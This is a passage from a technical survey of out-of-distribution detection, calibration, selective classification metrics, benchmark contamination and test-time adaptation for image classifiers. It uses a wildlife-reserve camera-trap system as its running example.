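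The size of these sets varied greatly. For chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 test images, but 0.86 on all of them. For sketches of common objects, Salaudeen and colleagues found a clearly negative correlation only on sets of up to about 250 of the 3,929 images. Their search proves that such sets exist, but not that the photos from any particular new site will resemble them. The search also needs labels and many trained models, so a reserve could not easily repeat it.

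A test on shifted data may not reveal a shortcut that also works on that data. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by their reliance on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that shares words with the question. They compared this ranking with the models' rankings on several test sets, using a correlation where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.70 for the ordinary laboratory test, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two of the five shifted tests. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels also fail on groups defined by strong shortcuts, according to *ODP-Bench* (2025).

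### Calibration after a shift

A ranger deciding which labels to check needs to know how far to trust the classifier's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. The tester sorts photos into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of photos in bin b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose the model gives all 900 day photos a confidence of 90% and all 100 night photos a confidence of 80%. The day photos have no calibration error, since 90% of their labels are right, but the night photos have an error of 40 points, since only 40% of their labels are right. ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40, or 4 points, so this average also hides the large error on the night photos.

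A classifier can become overconfident after a shift even if it would still give each photo the same label and confidence. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to 100 photos in good light, of which it labels 95 correctly, and to 100 in poor light, of which it labels 65 correctly. Overall, 160 of the 200 labels are right, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. At a site where all the photos it gives 80% confidence are in poor light, it is right only 65% of the time. At a site with only good light, it would be underconfident. Overconfidence is the more likely problem for the reserve, because laboratory datasets tend to leave out difficult photos.

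Developers often calibrate a network by dividing its logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of held-out photos. The constant suits the mix of photos in that set but may not suit a different mix, or photos unlike any in the set. *ShiftGuard* (2026) warns that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can become much worse under a shift.

A well-calibrated classifier may also be unable to reject its errors, because that requires giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 85% of photos and gives every one of them 85% confidence has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

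### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a system avoids errors by declining to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for accepting an input changes. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

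If the test includes unknown inputs, each one the system accepts counts as an error, just like a mislabelled lion. In the reserve's test on 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown photos, the system accepted 1,200 photos, including 45 known ones that it mislabelled and 300 of unknown species. Coverage was 1,200/2,000, or 60%, and selective risk was 345/1,200, or 29%. If the system had accepted everything, coverage would have been 100% and risk 55%.

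These figures depend on how common unknown animals are. If only 1% of the photos showed unknown animals, the same threshold would give a coverage of 89% and a risk of 5%. Open-set accuracy counts a rejected lion as an error. On the curve, rejecting a lion instead reduces coverage, and it also reduces risk if the classifier would have mislabelled the lion.

A developer can use the curve to choose a threshold. *ShiftGuard* describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a sample of labelled photos to find a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. Like calibration, the guarantee assumes that later photos come from the same distribution as the sample. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls covariate shift a critical but underexplored problem for this kind of system.

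### Judging the classifier and the rejection score together

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should test rejection scores on the errors a classifier actually makes. They point out that most work on OOD detection aims to prevent such errors but tests only whether a score detects inputs from a different source.

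Under their approach, the system should accept the photo of the buffalo in the fog if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, so nobody has to decide how much fog makes a photo out of distribution. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the task the same way. Its tests suggest that changes in appearance make it harder to separate known inputs both from unknown ones and from those the classifier mislabels.

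A score that does well at one of these jobs may do badly at the other. In one test in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating known from unknown pictures, but only 0.63 for separating correctly labelled known pictures from mislabelled ones.

Jaeger and colleagues also object to evaluating a confidence score separately from the classifier. Some scores require changes to how the network trains or runs, which can change its accuracy. A change that adds many easily detected errors could improve the AUROC for detecting errors. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and a system can improve by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence scores.

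The table shows some of their AURC results for a ResNet-50 on camera-trap photos. The dropout version of softmax runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the results. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class.

| Rejection score | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Unknown species added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.217 |
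| Softmax with dropout | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.180 |
| Maximum logit | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.240 |
| ConfidNet | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.214 |

Across all the datasets, no published method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of shifts. The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance did best mainly on far unknowns, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

Earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. Computers usually store these probabilities with about seven digits, so many very high confidences round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, storing more digits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

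In the tests with unknown species, Jaeger and colleagues removed the photos of known species that the classifier had mislabelled, so that the results would reflect how well each score handled new classes. The results therefore don't quite test the whole system. A reserve choosing a system should leave those photos in, because its rangers will have to deal with mislabelled known species as well as errors on unknown ones.

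Other researchers have adopted AURC. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), for example, uses it for networks that outline structures in medical scans. But in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, (2024) show that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the new curve is called AUGRC.

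Suppose a system ranks four photos by confidence and has mislabelled one of them. The table shows the average risk as the system accepts one, two, three and then all four photos.

| Confidence rank of the mislabelled photo | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 4 (lowest) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Moving the error from second to first adds 0.25 to AURC, but moving it from fourth to third adds only 0.08. With AUGRC, each step adds the same amount, about 0.06. In practice, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 rejection scores on five of six datasets.

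Neither area shows which photos a system rejects. If the reserve's system rejected all 100 night photos and accepted all 900 day photos, coverage would be 90% and selective risk would fall from 15% to 10%, but the reserve would have no automatic count of any animal that comes out only at night. Reporting coverage and risk separately for day and night would reveal the problem.

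## How benchmarks stand in for the real world, and where they mislead

A benchmark is a test that lets researchers compare methods on the same data. To test how well a model rejects unknown inputs, a benchmark needs pictures of known classes and pictures that represent unknown ones. Researchers can't sample everything a model will encounter in use, so they usually build both groups from existing datasets.

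### Held-out classes and second datasets

One kind of benchmark splits the classes of a single dataset. In a common version, the model trains on six CIFAR-10 classes, and the other four appear only in the test. All the pictures come from the same source, so a detector can't use style to pick out those from unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues object that such tests are small and don't clearly define what counts as a new class. In a related test, the model trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplane, car, ship and truck, and has to reject pictures from CIFAR-100 classes such as bicycle, bee and baby. Four classes are too few to teach a network what separates one class from another, so a high score may reflect only simpler differences between the pictures.

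The alternative is to treat every class in the dataset as known and take the unknowns from a second dataset. The classifier can then cover all of the first dataset's classes, but the second dataset usually differs in style as well as in class. Wang and colleagues give the example of testing ImageNet classifiers on scenes from the Places dataset.

The reserve could run into either problem. If it held three of its ten species out of training, it would learn only how the system handles those three as unknown animals. If it tested with tourists' photos of porcupines instead, a detector could reject them as unknown because they are sharp and well lit, then accept a blurred porcupine in an infrared picture as a known species.

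### A common test and harder unknowns

Researchers were using different tests, and some reported results only on datasets where their methods did well. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by bringing 35 methods and nine benchmarks into one codebase. Where the unknowns came from a second dataset, it divided them into near and far. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the near unknowns are pictures of other objects, and the far ones include digits, textures and scenes.

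In an earlier version of the OpenOOD benchmark, some classes were used as examples of unknowns in training and again as unknowns in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who revised the benchmark in 2023, say this turned detection into ordinary classification, because the network had already seen what it had to reject. Their revision, OpenOOD v1.5, keeps the two groups of classes separate. They tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and no method was best on every dataset.

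The Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues defines "new class" more clearly. Its ImageNet part takes unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, which arranges them in a tree, with elephant under mammal and mammal under animal. For each candidate class, the researchers added up its distances along the tree to all the known classes. They chose 1,000 distant classes as the easy split and 1,000 close ones as the hard split. For birds, they compared species by 312 visual attributes, such as the shape of the bill.

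Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the gap between the easy and hard splits. AUROC therefore depends far more on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones than on how many there are, but openness measures only their number.

### Known classes among the unknowns

Many of these unknown sets contain known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet. The table gives the share of pictures, excluding unclear ones, that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

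| Set of "unknown" pictures | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| 360 classes used to test OpenMax | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels, and comparing class names would reveal it. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Comparing names would not reveal pictures that contain a known object by accident, such as an aeroplane in a photo labelled "sky".

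These pictures can make a better detector look worse. Suppose 400 of the reserve's 1,000 "unknown" photos have a lion or another known animal in the background, and the system should accept those.

| Detector | Accepted, of 400 with a known animal | Accepted, of 600 without | Measured FPR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 60 | 44% | 10% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 32% | 20% |

Detector A is better on both groups, but B gets the better score because it overlooks more lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar distortion in real results. When they removed the pictures of known classes from Species, FPR95 for a vision transformer fell by 26 points with softmax and 33 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty pictures had made the Mahalanobis distance's advantage look smaller than it was.

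Their replacement, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every picture themselves and dropped any that were ambiguous. Because NINCO groups its pictures by class, researchers can also see which unknown classes detectors fail to flag. The best detector in their tests accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels.

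Balachandran describes a form of contamination in which a benchmark labels a class unknown but leaves its examples in the data used to define the known classes. The detector then scores those examples as especially familiar, which can push AUROC below 0.5.

### New classes without a new style

Most of NINCO's pictures come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the known ones in style. *ImageNet-OOD* aimed to remove that difference too by taking its 31,807 pictures, in 637 classes, from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected pictures in the same way as for the 1,000 known classes. The researchers excluded classes above or below a known class in the tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also excluded classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins.

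Much of the apparent progress in detection disappeared on this dataset. The table compares three scores with softmax, averaged over 13 networks. ViM combines energy with a measure of how far an input's features are from the main directions in which the training features vary.

| Score | AUROC gain over softmax, OpenImage-O | AUROC gain over softmax, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 5.5 points | −0.3 points |
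| ViM | 4.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Maximum logit | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |

One explanation is that the newer scores respond strongly to style. In the paper's example, ViM at first ranked an ostrich photo as more familiar than 99% of the unknown pictures. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, ViM ranked it above only 62% of them, although the classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich.

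ImageNet-OOD may still contain some known objects, because the final check for mislabelled pictures took six hours, less than a second per picture if one person looked at them all. More importantly for the reserve, the researchers removed every class of living thing because the tree arranges them inconsistently, so a good result on the dataset is no evidence that a detector can reject an unfamiliar antelope.

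*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its unknowns from ImageNet's own validation set, so image style should be even less of a clue to which pictures are unknown. Annotators reviewed 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any known class. One is labelled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The annotators confirmed 655 pictures as unknown, found a known class in 962 and could not settle the other 980.

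No combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 51% on the 655 pictures. With one strong network, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. These pictures are unusually difficult because people had mistaken each of them for a known class. The result measures how well detectors handle close lookalikes, but it probably overstates how often they would fail on the unknowns most systems encounter.

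### Medical images

A benchmark of ordinary photographs may also be a poor guide to other kinds of image. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets. The classifiers identified dividing cells on microscope slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table gives AUROCs on near unknowns. For comparison, the first column gives results for the same methods on ImageNet-OOD, from the paper of that name.

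| Score | ImageNet photos | Slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The maximum logit was the best of these five scores on photographs and the worst on medical images. The two studies used different networks, but when Gutbrod and colleagues compared their results with OpenOOD's on ImageNet, they also found that scores based on features tended to do better on medical images and scores based on logits or probabilities did better on photographs. They suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep the features of known inputs closer together, but they did not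 test this.

The surgery results show how a confidence score can be worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the classifier labelled an instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar operations and 94% on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which used different instruments.

A method that combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network had the highest medical average, 0.96. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so this method detects a new scanner or stain well. It did much worse on slides that came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data but showed a different type of tumour. Some of the benchmark's "unknowns" are known classes in an unfamiliar form. For example, the near unknowns for the brain-scan classifier include CT scans of people from the same study, for whom "healthy" or "Alzheimer's" is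 still the correct label.

### Other sources of inflated results

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and several earlier papers chose those settings using the same unknowns that appear in the test. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside validation unknowns whose classes don't appear in the test. For ImageNet, however, these come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies some of the test pictures, so the validation and test pictures may share a style. Gutbrod and colleagues used separate pictures for tuning but took them from the same datasets as the test unknowns. A hospital that can't collect its unknowns in advance should expect lower scores than those reported.

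Pretraining on the "unknown" classes can also inflate scores. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, raise this concern about networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and tested on ImageNet-OOD, and Li and colleagues' results on that benchmark suggest the same problem. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such pretraining helped about as much with the NINCO classes missing from ImageNet-21K as with those it contains. Pretraining may therefore help mainly by producing better features in general. To avoid the problem in their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues pretrained their networks on scenes.

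Tests with only far unknowns can make detection look almost solved, and by 2022 scores on some older benchmarks exceeded 99%. But a detector can still fail on inputs that look easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. A ConvNeXt network with the Mahalanobis distance as its detection score accepted all of them as known, even though the same score worked well on natural pictures.

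Another common simplification is to use equal numbers of known and unknown pictures. Each split in the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark has 50,000 of each. Where unknowns are rare, as they may be at the reserve, a larger share of rejections would be wrong than in such a test.

### Compression and image size

In GenImage, a dataset of real and AI-generated pictures, the real pictures are JPEGs, which discard some fine detail to save space, and the fakes are PNGs, which lose nothing. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage use this difference as a shortcut. When the researchers lightly compressed the test pictures, average accuracy was only 54%, because the detectors mistook most of the compressed fakes for real pictures.

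Compression might also have destroyed traces left by the generators. To test whether this was the whole explanation, the researchers used uncompressed photos of real faces, which contain no such traces. A detector classified 80% of them as real before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Compression itself therefore made the detector more likely to classify a picture as real.

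Picture size was also a shortcut, because each generator in GenImage makes pictures of one fixed size. Grommelt and colleagues retrained a detector on real and fake pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. Its average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though it trained on less than a quarter as many pictures. But detectors trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion got about 7 points worse at recognising fakes from Wukong, a generator whose pictures are the same size. The shortcut had inflated their accuracy on Wukong while lowering it on other generators.

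Detectors that need no training on real and fake examples can't learn this shortcut, but the format difference can still distort tests of them. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found that one such detector seemed to improve when they compressed the GenImage pictures heavily, with AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. When they gave the real and fake pictures the same initial compression, the rise was half as large. Resizing the pictures had a much larger effect. For fakes from the generator BigGAN, another version of the detector scored 0.91 with resizing and 0.53 at the original resolution.

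### A test set for the reserve

Suppose the reserve's developers want to claim that, over the next year, their system will reject at least 70% of photos of other species and at most 10% of photos of the ten known ones. None of the benchmarks above could support that claim, because none includes photos from the reserve.

ICONIC-444 is an example of a test built for one kind of deployment, industrial sorting. Krumpl and colleagues used a prototype sorting machine to take 3.1 million pictures of 444 kinds of small object, mostly food. In one task, the known classes are 12 kinds of wheat, the near unknowns are other foods, and the far unknowns include glass and stones. Six further classes are used only for tuning. All the objects fall past the same camera against the same blue background, so differences in image style are little help in spotting the unknowns. However, the researchers photographed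 each class separately, so the dataset doesn't show how often stones turn up among wheat.

The reserve's test photos, known and unknown, should likewise come from its own cameras. They should be newer than the training photos and cover day and night in every season. If the claim is to include new sites, some test photos must come from cameras that supplied no training photos.

A random sample of everything the cameras record would show how common unknown animals are. If they make up 1% of the photos, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100. A measured rejection rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 9 points, or more if several photos show the same animal. To narrow this margin, the developers could add photos of rare species from the same cameras, then weight the results by how often each species appears in the random sample.

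They should also report results separately for each kind of unknown. Motion-triggered cameras take many pictures with no animal in them, and a detector could get a high AUROC largely by rejecting bare grass. The claim is about other species, so empty frames, trucks and black frames from a failed flash shouldn't count towards the 70%. Unfamiliar antelopes should have their own result, since they are the most likely to be accepted.

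Someone must search each "unknown" photo for known animals in the background. Before the test, the developers should decide the right output for a photo of a zebra with a lion behind it. They should keep photos that experts can't identify in a separate group and report its size, because the system will receive such photos in use.

The species used to set the threshold must not appear among the test unknowns. For example, the developers could set the threshold with porcupines and cattle, then test it on giraffes and aardvarks. Giraffes are a fair test of this claim even if they appeared in the pretraining data, but a claim about animals missing from that data would have to be tested on photos of such animals.

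## Adapting and monitoring a model after deployment

A classifier that passes such a test can still lose accuracy later, for example when the reserve replaces its cameras. Labelling new photos and retraining the model takes time. Test-time adaptation is quicker. It adjusts some of the model's settings as unlabelled photos arrive.

### How test-time adaptation works

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, changes only a network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the features to a standard average and spread, then multiply each feature by one adjustable number and add another. Tent processes photos in batches of, say, 64, repeating the same steps for each batch.

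1. Run the photos through the network, rescaling with the average and spread of this batch instead of those from training.
2. Calculate the entropy of each photo's class probabilities, H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.
3. Change the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the average entropy.
4. Keep the changes for the next batch.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. If a model gives a photo of a lion in snow probabilities of 0.6 for lion, 0.3 for hyena and 0.1 for elephant, the entropy is 0.90. An update that changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 lowers it to 0.61. The model has no label to check "lion" against, so the method depends on most of its top answers already being right.

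A photo of a porcupine that the model scores 0.6 for hyena goes through the same update. The update makes the model more certain about an animal it should reject, and also changes how it handles later photos.

The final layer's weights stay fixed, so an update can raise the top logit either by turning the feature vector towards the weights of the top class or by making the vector longer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, found that updates mainly make the vector longer, for images of both known and unknown classes. They tested the adaptation method Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions, using corrupted images of house numbers as the unknowns. The AUROC for separating known from unknown images fell from 0.78 without adaptation to 0.65 with it.

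### Filtering out the unknowns

Later methods try to keep unknown inputs out of the updates. SAR skips photos with high prediction entropy, and SoTTA learns only from those with high softmax confidence. OSTTA skips a photo if an update makes the model less confident about it. UniEnt sorts photos by how closely their features match the known classes, then lowers prediction entropy for those that seem known and raises it for the rest.

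Sorting errors can make matters worse, because UniEnt then makes the model more certain about a porcupine or less certain about a lion. Zhao and colleagues sorted pictures by entropy on four corrupted datasets. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers, they put 24% to 40% of the pictures in the wrong group.

Li and Shelhamer compared these methods on two datasets in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026). In the CIFAR-10-C test, the unknowns were pictures of house numbers, which made up half of each batch, and they reset the model before each new kind of corruption. In the ImageNet-C test, the unknowns were corrupted pictures of classes similar to ImageNet's, and the model kept its changes throughout. The table shows accuracy on known classes, before any rejection.

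| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | ImageNet-C accuracy, 25% unknown | ImageNet-C accuracy, 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.78 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.70 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 0.81 | 29.6% | 18.4% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 0.74 | 40.1% | 35.0% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.87 | 36.7% | 32.4% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.68 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Tent with sigmoid | 85.1% | 0.83 | 8.3% | 5.8% |

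On CIFAR-10-C, SoTTA had the highest accuracy but was the worst at detecting unknowns (lowest AUROC), while UniEnt was the best at detecting them but slightly less accurate than the others. The methods' own filters were unreliable. SAR's filter rejected only 9% of the house numbers. UniEnt's filter rejected 77%, but with it the system accepted and correctly labelled only 69% of the known pictures.

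On ImageNet-C, Tent and SoTTA did much worse than no adaptation, probably because harmful updates built up when nobody reset the model. Unknown inputs were not the main cause, since the two methods scored only 9.6% and 6.8% even without them. OSTTA and UniEnt roughly doubled the accuracy of the unadapted network, but no method raised AUROC above 0.54 on this network. With either of these two methods, the reserve would get more correct labels but would still be almost unable to reject new species.

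Accuracy fell for every adapted method as the share of unknowns rose from 25% to 75%, but detection did not always get worse. UniEnt's AUROC, for example, rose from 0.47 to 0.54. When unknowns arrived in separate batches, longer runs of these batches had little effect on most methods.

Part of the reason may be the first step of Tent's procedure. When a batch contains both known and unknown photos, the unknown photos of porcupines change the average and spread that the network uses to process the known photos of lions. Some networks instead normalise each photo separately. With one such network, a vision transformer, SAR's accuracy stayed between 54% and 56% whatever the share of unknowns. This network also differed from the others in design, so normalisation may not explain all of its stability.

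Li and Shelhamer's own baseline replaces softmax with the sigmoid function, which gives each class a separate probability:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Suppose a model with three classes, none of them porcupine, is shown a porcupine and outputs logits of −2, −3 and −4. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.67, whereas sigmoids give the three classes 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02. Lowering entropy pushes the sigmoid probabilities towards zero, so the model can become more certain that the animal belongs to none of the three classes. To use sigmoids this way, a developer first has to retrain the final layer, which requires the original training data.

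With Tent, the sigmoid raised AUROC on CIFAR-10-C from 0.70 to 0.83 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. It did not prevent the collapse on ImageNet-C. On cartoons, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, it raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.57 but lowered accuracy from 41% to 33%.

### Neural collapse

In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapt a network without its training data by using the final layer's weights for each class as a substitute for the average of that class's features. This relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a network has trained for long enough: the features of each class gather tightly around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the weights for each class point in the same direction as its average.

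Their method, ReNC, measures the angle between each photo's features and the nearest class direction. For each batch, it finds the threshold that divides these values into the two most compact groups, and it treats the more distant group as unknown. It then lowers entropy for the known group, pulls those features towards their nearest class average, and moves the averages towards the new photos:

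new average = κ × old average + (1 − κ) × average of this batch's photos assigned to the class

The more photos a class receives in the batch, the smaller κ becomes and the further the class's average moves. A class with no photos keeps its old average.

Lin and colleagues report the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of known inputs labelled correctly and the share of unknown inputs rejected. On ImageNet-C, ReNC scored 52% to 54%, depending on the unknowns, and the next best method scored 34% to 47%. Most of ReNC's lead came from moving the averages. With random noise as the unknowns, ReNC scored 32% when the averages were fixed and 54% when they moved.

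All the unknowns in that test were noise, handwritten digits or house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet's photos. On CIFAR-10-C, ReNC led by 4 to 6 points when the unknowns were of these kinds, but by less than one point when they were pictures of other objects. The result is an advance in adapting to known classes, but weak evidence that the method could reject unknowns that resemble those classes, such as an unfamiliar antelope. Its scores are not comparable with Li and Shelhamer's because their tests used different measures and harder unknowns.

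ReNC could also have trouble at a reserve where unknown animals are rare. If they make up 1% of photos, about half of all batches of 64 contain none, but the threshold would split each batch in two anyway and reject some known animals. Lin and colleagues tested ratios no lower than one unknown to five known. Another part of the training loss favours equal numbers of each class, which would be wrong during a wildebeest migration, when one species dominates the photos.

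*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guards against one danger of moving averages. It does part of its sorting with an unchanged copy of the original model, so earlier mistakes can't distort that part. Its average OSCR score was 2.1 points higher than the strongest rivals' on the CIFAR benchmarks and 1.3 points higher on TinyImageNet-C.

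Some methods instead try to restore the overall statistics that the features had in training. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample that shows why this may not be enough. Suppose lion features lie at (1, 0), hyena at (−1, 0), elephant at (0, 1) and buffalo at (0, −1), and a new camera reverses every sign. With equal numbers of each animal, the average, the spread and the similarities between photos do not change, so the method makes no correction. Yet the model now labels every lion a hyena and every elephant a buffalo. To address this, Bian and colleagues train a small correction network on labelled pairs of clean and corrupted pictures before deployment, and leave it unchanged in use.

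### Open-set domain adaptation

A wildlife reserve that still has its model's training photos can wait until it has a large set of unlabelled photos from the new site, then train on both sets. Researchers call this open-set domain adaptation when the new site may have species missing from the training photos, such as porcupines. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, because porcupines appear only in the new one. But if the new site is also snowier, the classifier may learn to detect snow instead of porcupines.

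CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, looks for a rule that flags as many new photos as possible but almost none of the training photos (at most 1% in their experiments). Suppose snow appears in 5% of the training photos and 60% of the new ones, and porcupines appear in 7% of the new ones. A rule that flags snow would exceed the 1% limit, but a rule that flags quills would not.

CoLOR needs the two assumptions given earlier, that porcupines are perfectly separable from known animals and that any photo of a known animal from the new site could also have appeared in training. If no training photo had snow, the snow rule would flag 60% of the new photos without breaking the limit, and CoLOR would select it. In practice, the same could happen if only 0.5% of training photos had snow.

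Under these assumptions, unlimited data and perfect optimisation would be enough to identify the new class. With limited data, the guarantee covers only a linear model with one known class, normally distributed noise, more features than examples and further limits on the size of the shift. In that setting, CoLOR's AUROC is above 0.9 with high probability, while the common approach does worse than guessing. If the two sets are the same size, the guarantee applies only when the new class makes up less than about 0.2% of the new photos.

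The experiments went well beyond that setting. In one, the known classes were indoor scenes whose mix of subtypes changed, and about 7% of the new pictures showed a type of outdoor scene. The common approach had a perfect AUPR when the known classes stayed the same but only 0.54 when they changed, compared with 0.91 for CoLOR. On CIFAR-100, CoLOR's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the best other method (0.77 against 0.76), and several methods had a better OSCR.

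### Estimating accuracy without labels

The reserve needs to know how accurate its model still is, whether or not the model adapts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to estimate this without new labels, by reweighting old results. If the classifier was right on 90% of day photos and 40% of night photos, and three quarters of the new photos were taken at night, the estimate is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40%, or 52.5%. This assumes that the correct label for a given input has not changed. The estimate also fails if the new night photos are foggier than the old ones, unless the weights account for fog.

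Other estimators use the classifier's confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled photos above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those photos. If accuracy was 85% and 85% of those photos had a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 60% of the new photos are above it, the estimated accuracy is 60%. A porcupine classified as a hyena with 99% confidence would count towards that 60%.

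*ODP-Bench* compared ten estimators on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the correlation between the models' estimated and true rankings, and counted an estimator as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10-C, but none was on either of the two wildlife-camera datasets.

The estimators did worst on three datasets where a strong shortcut fails for a subgroup. In one of them, CelebA, most blond people in the training photos are women, but the test photos show blond men. Models tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence, so a confidence-based estimator counts the errors as correct answers. Averaged over all ten estimators, the correlation was 0.04 on CelebA, 0.06 on birds photographed against misleading backgrounds and −0.25 on chest X-rays.

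Shortcuts seem to be the main reason ATC failed on these test groups, although each group also contains only one class. When the researchers tested five of the estimators on single classes from a dataset without such a strong shortcut, ATC's correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.39 on the three subgroups. Having only one class probably does matter for estimators that compare the predicted mix of classes with the mix in labelled data. They would estimate a high error rate for a model that correctly labelled every man in a group of blond men as blond.

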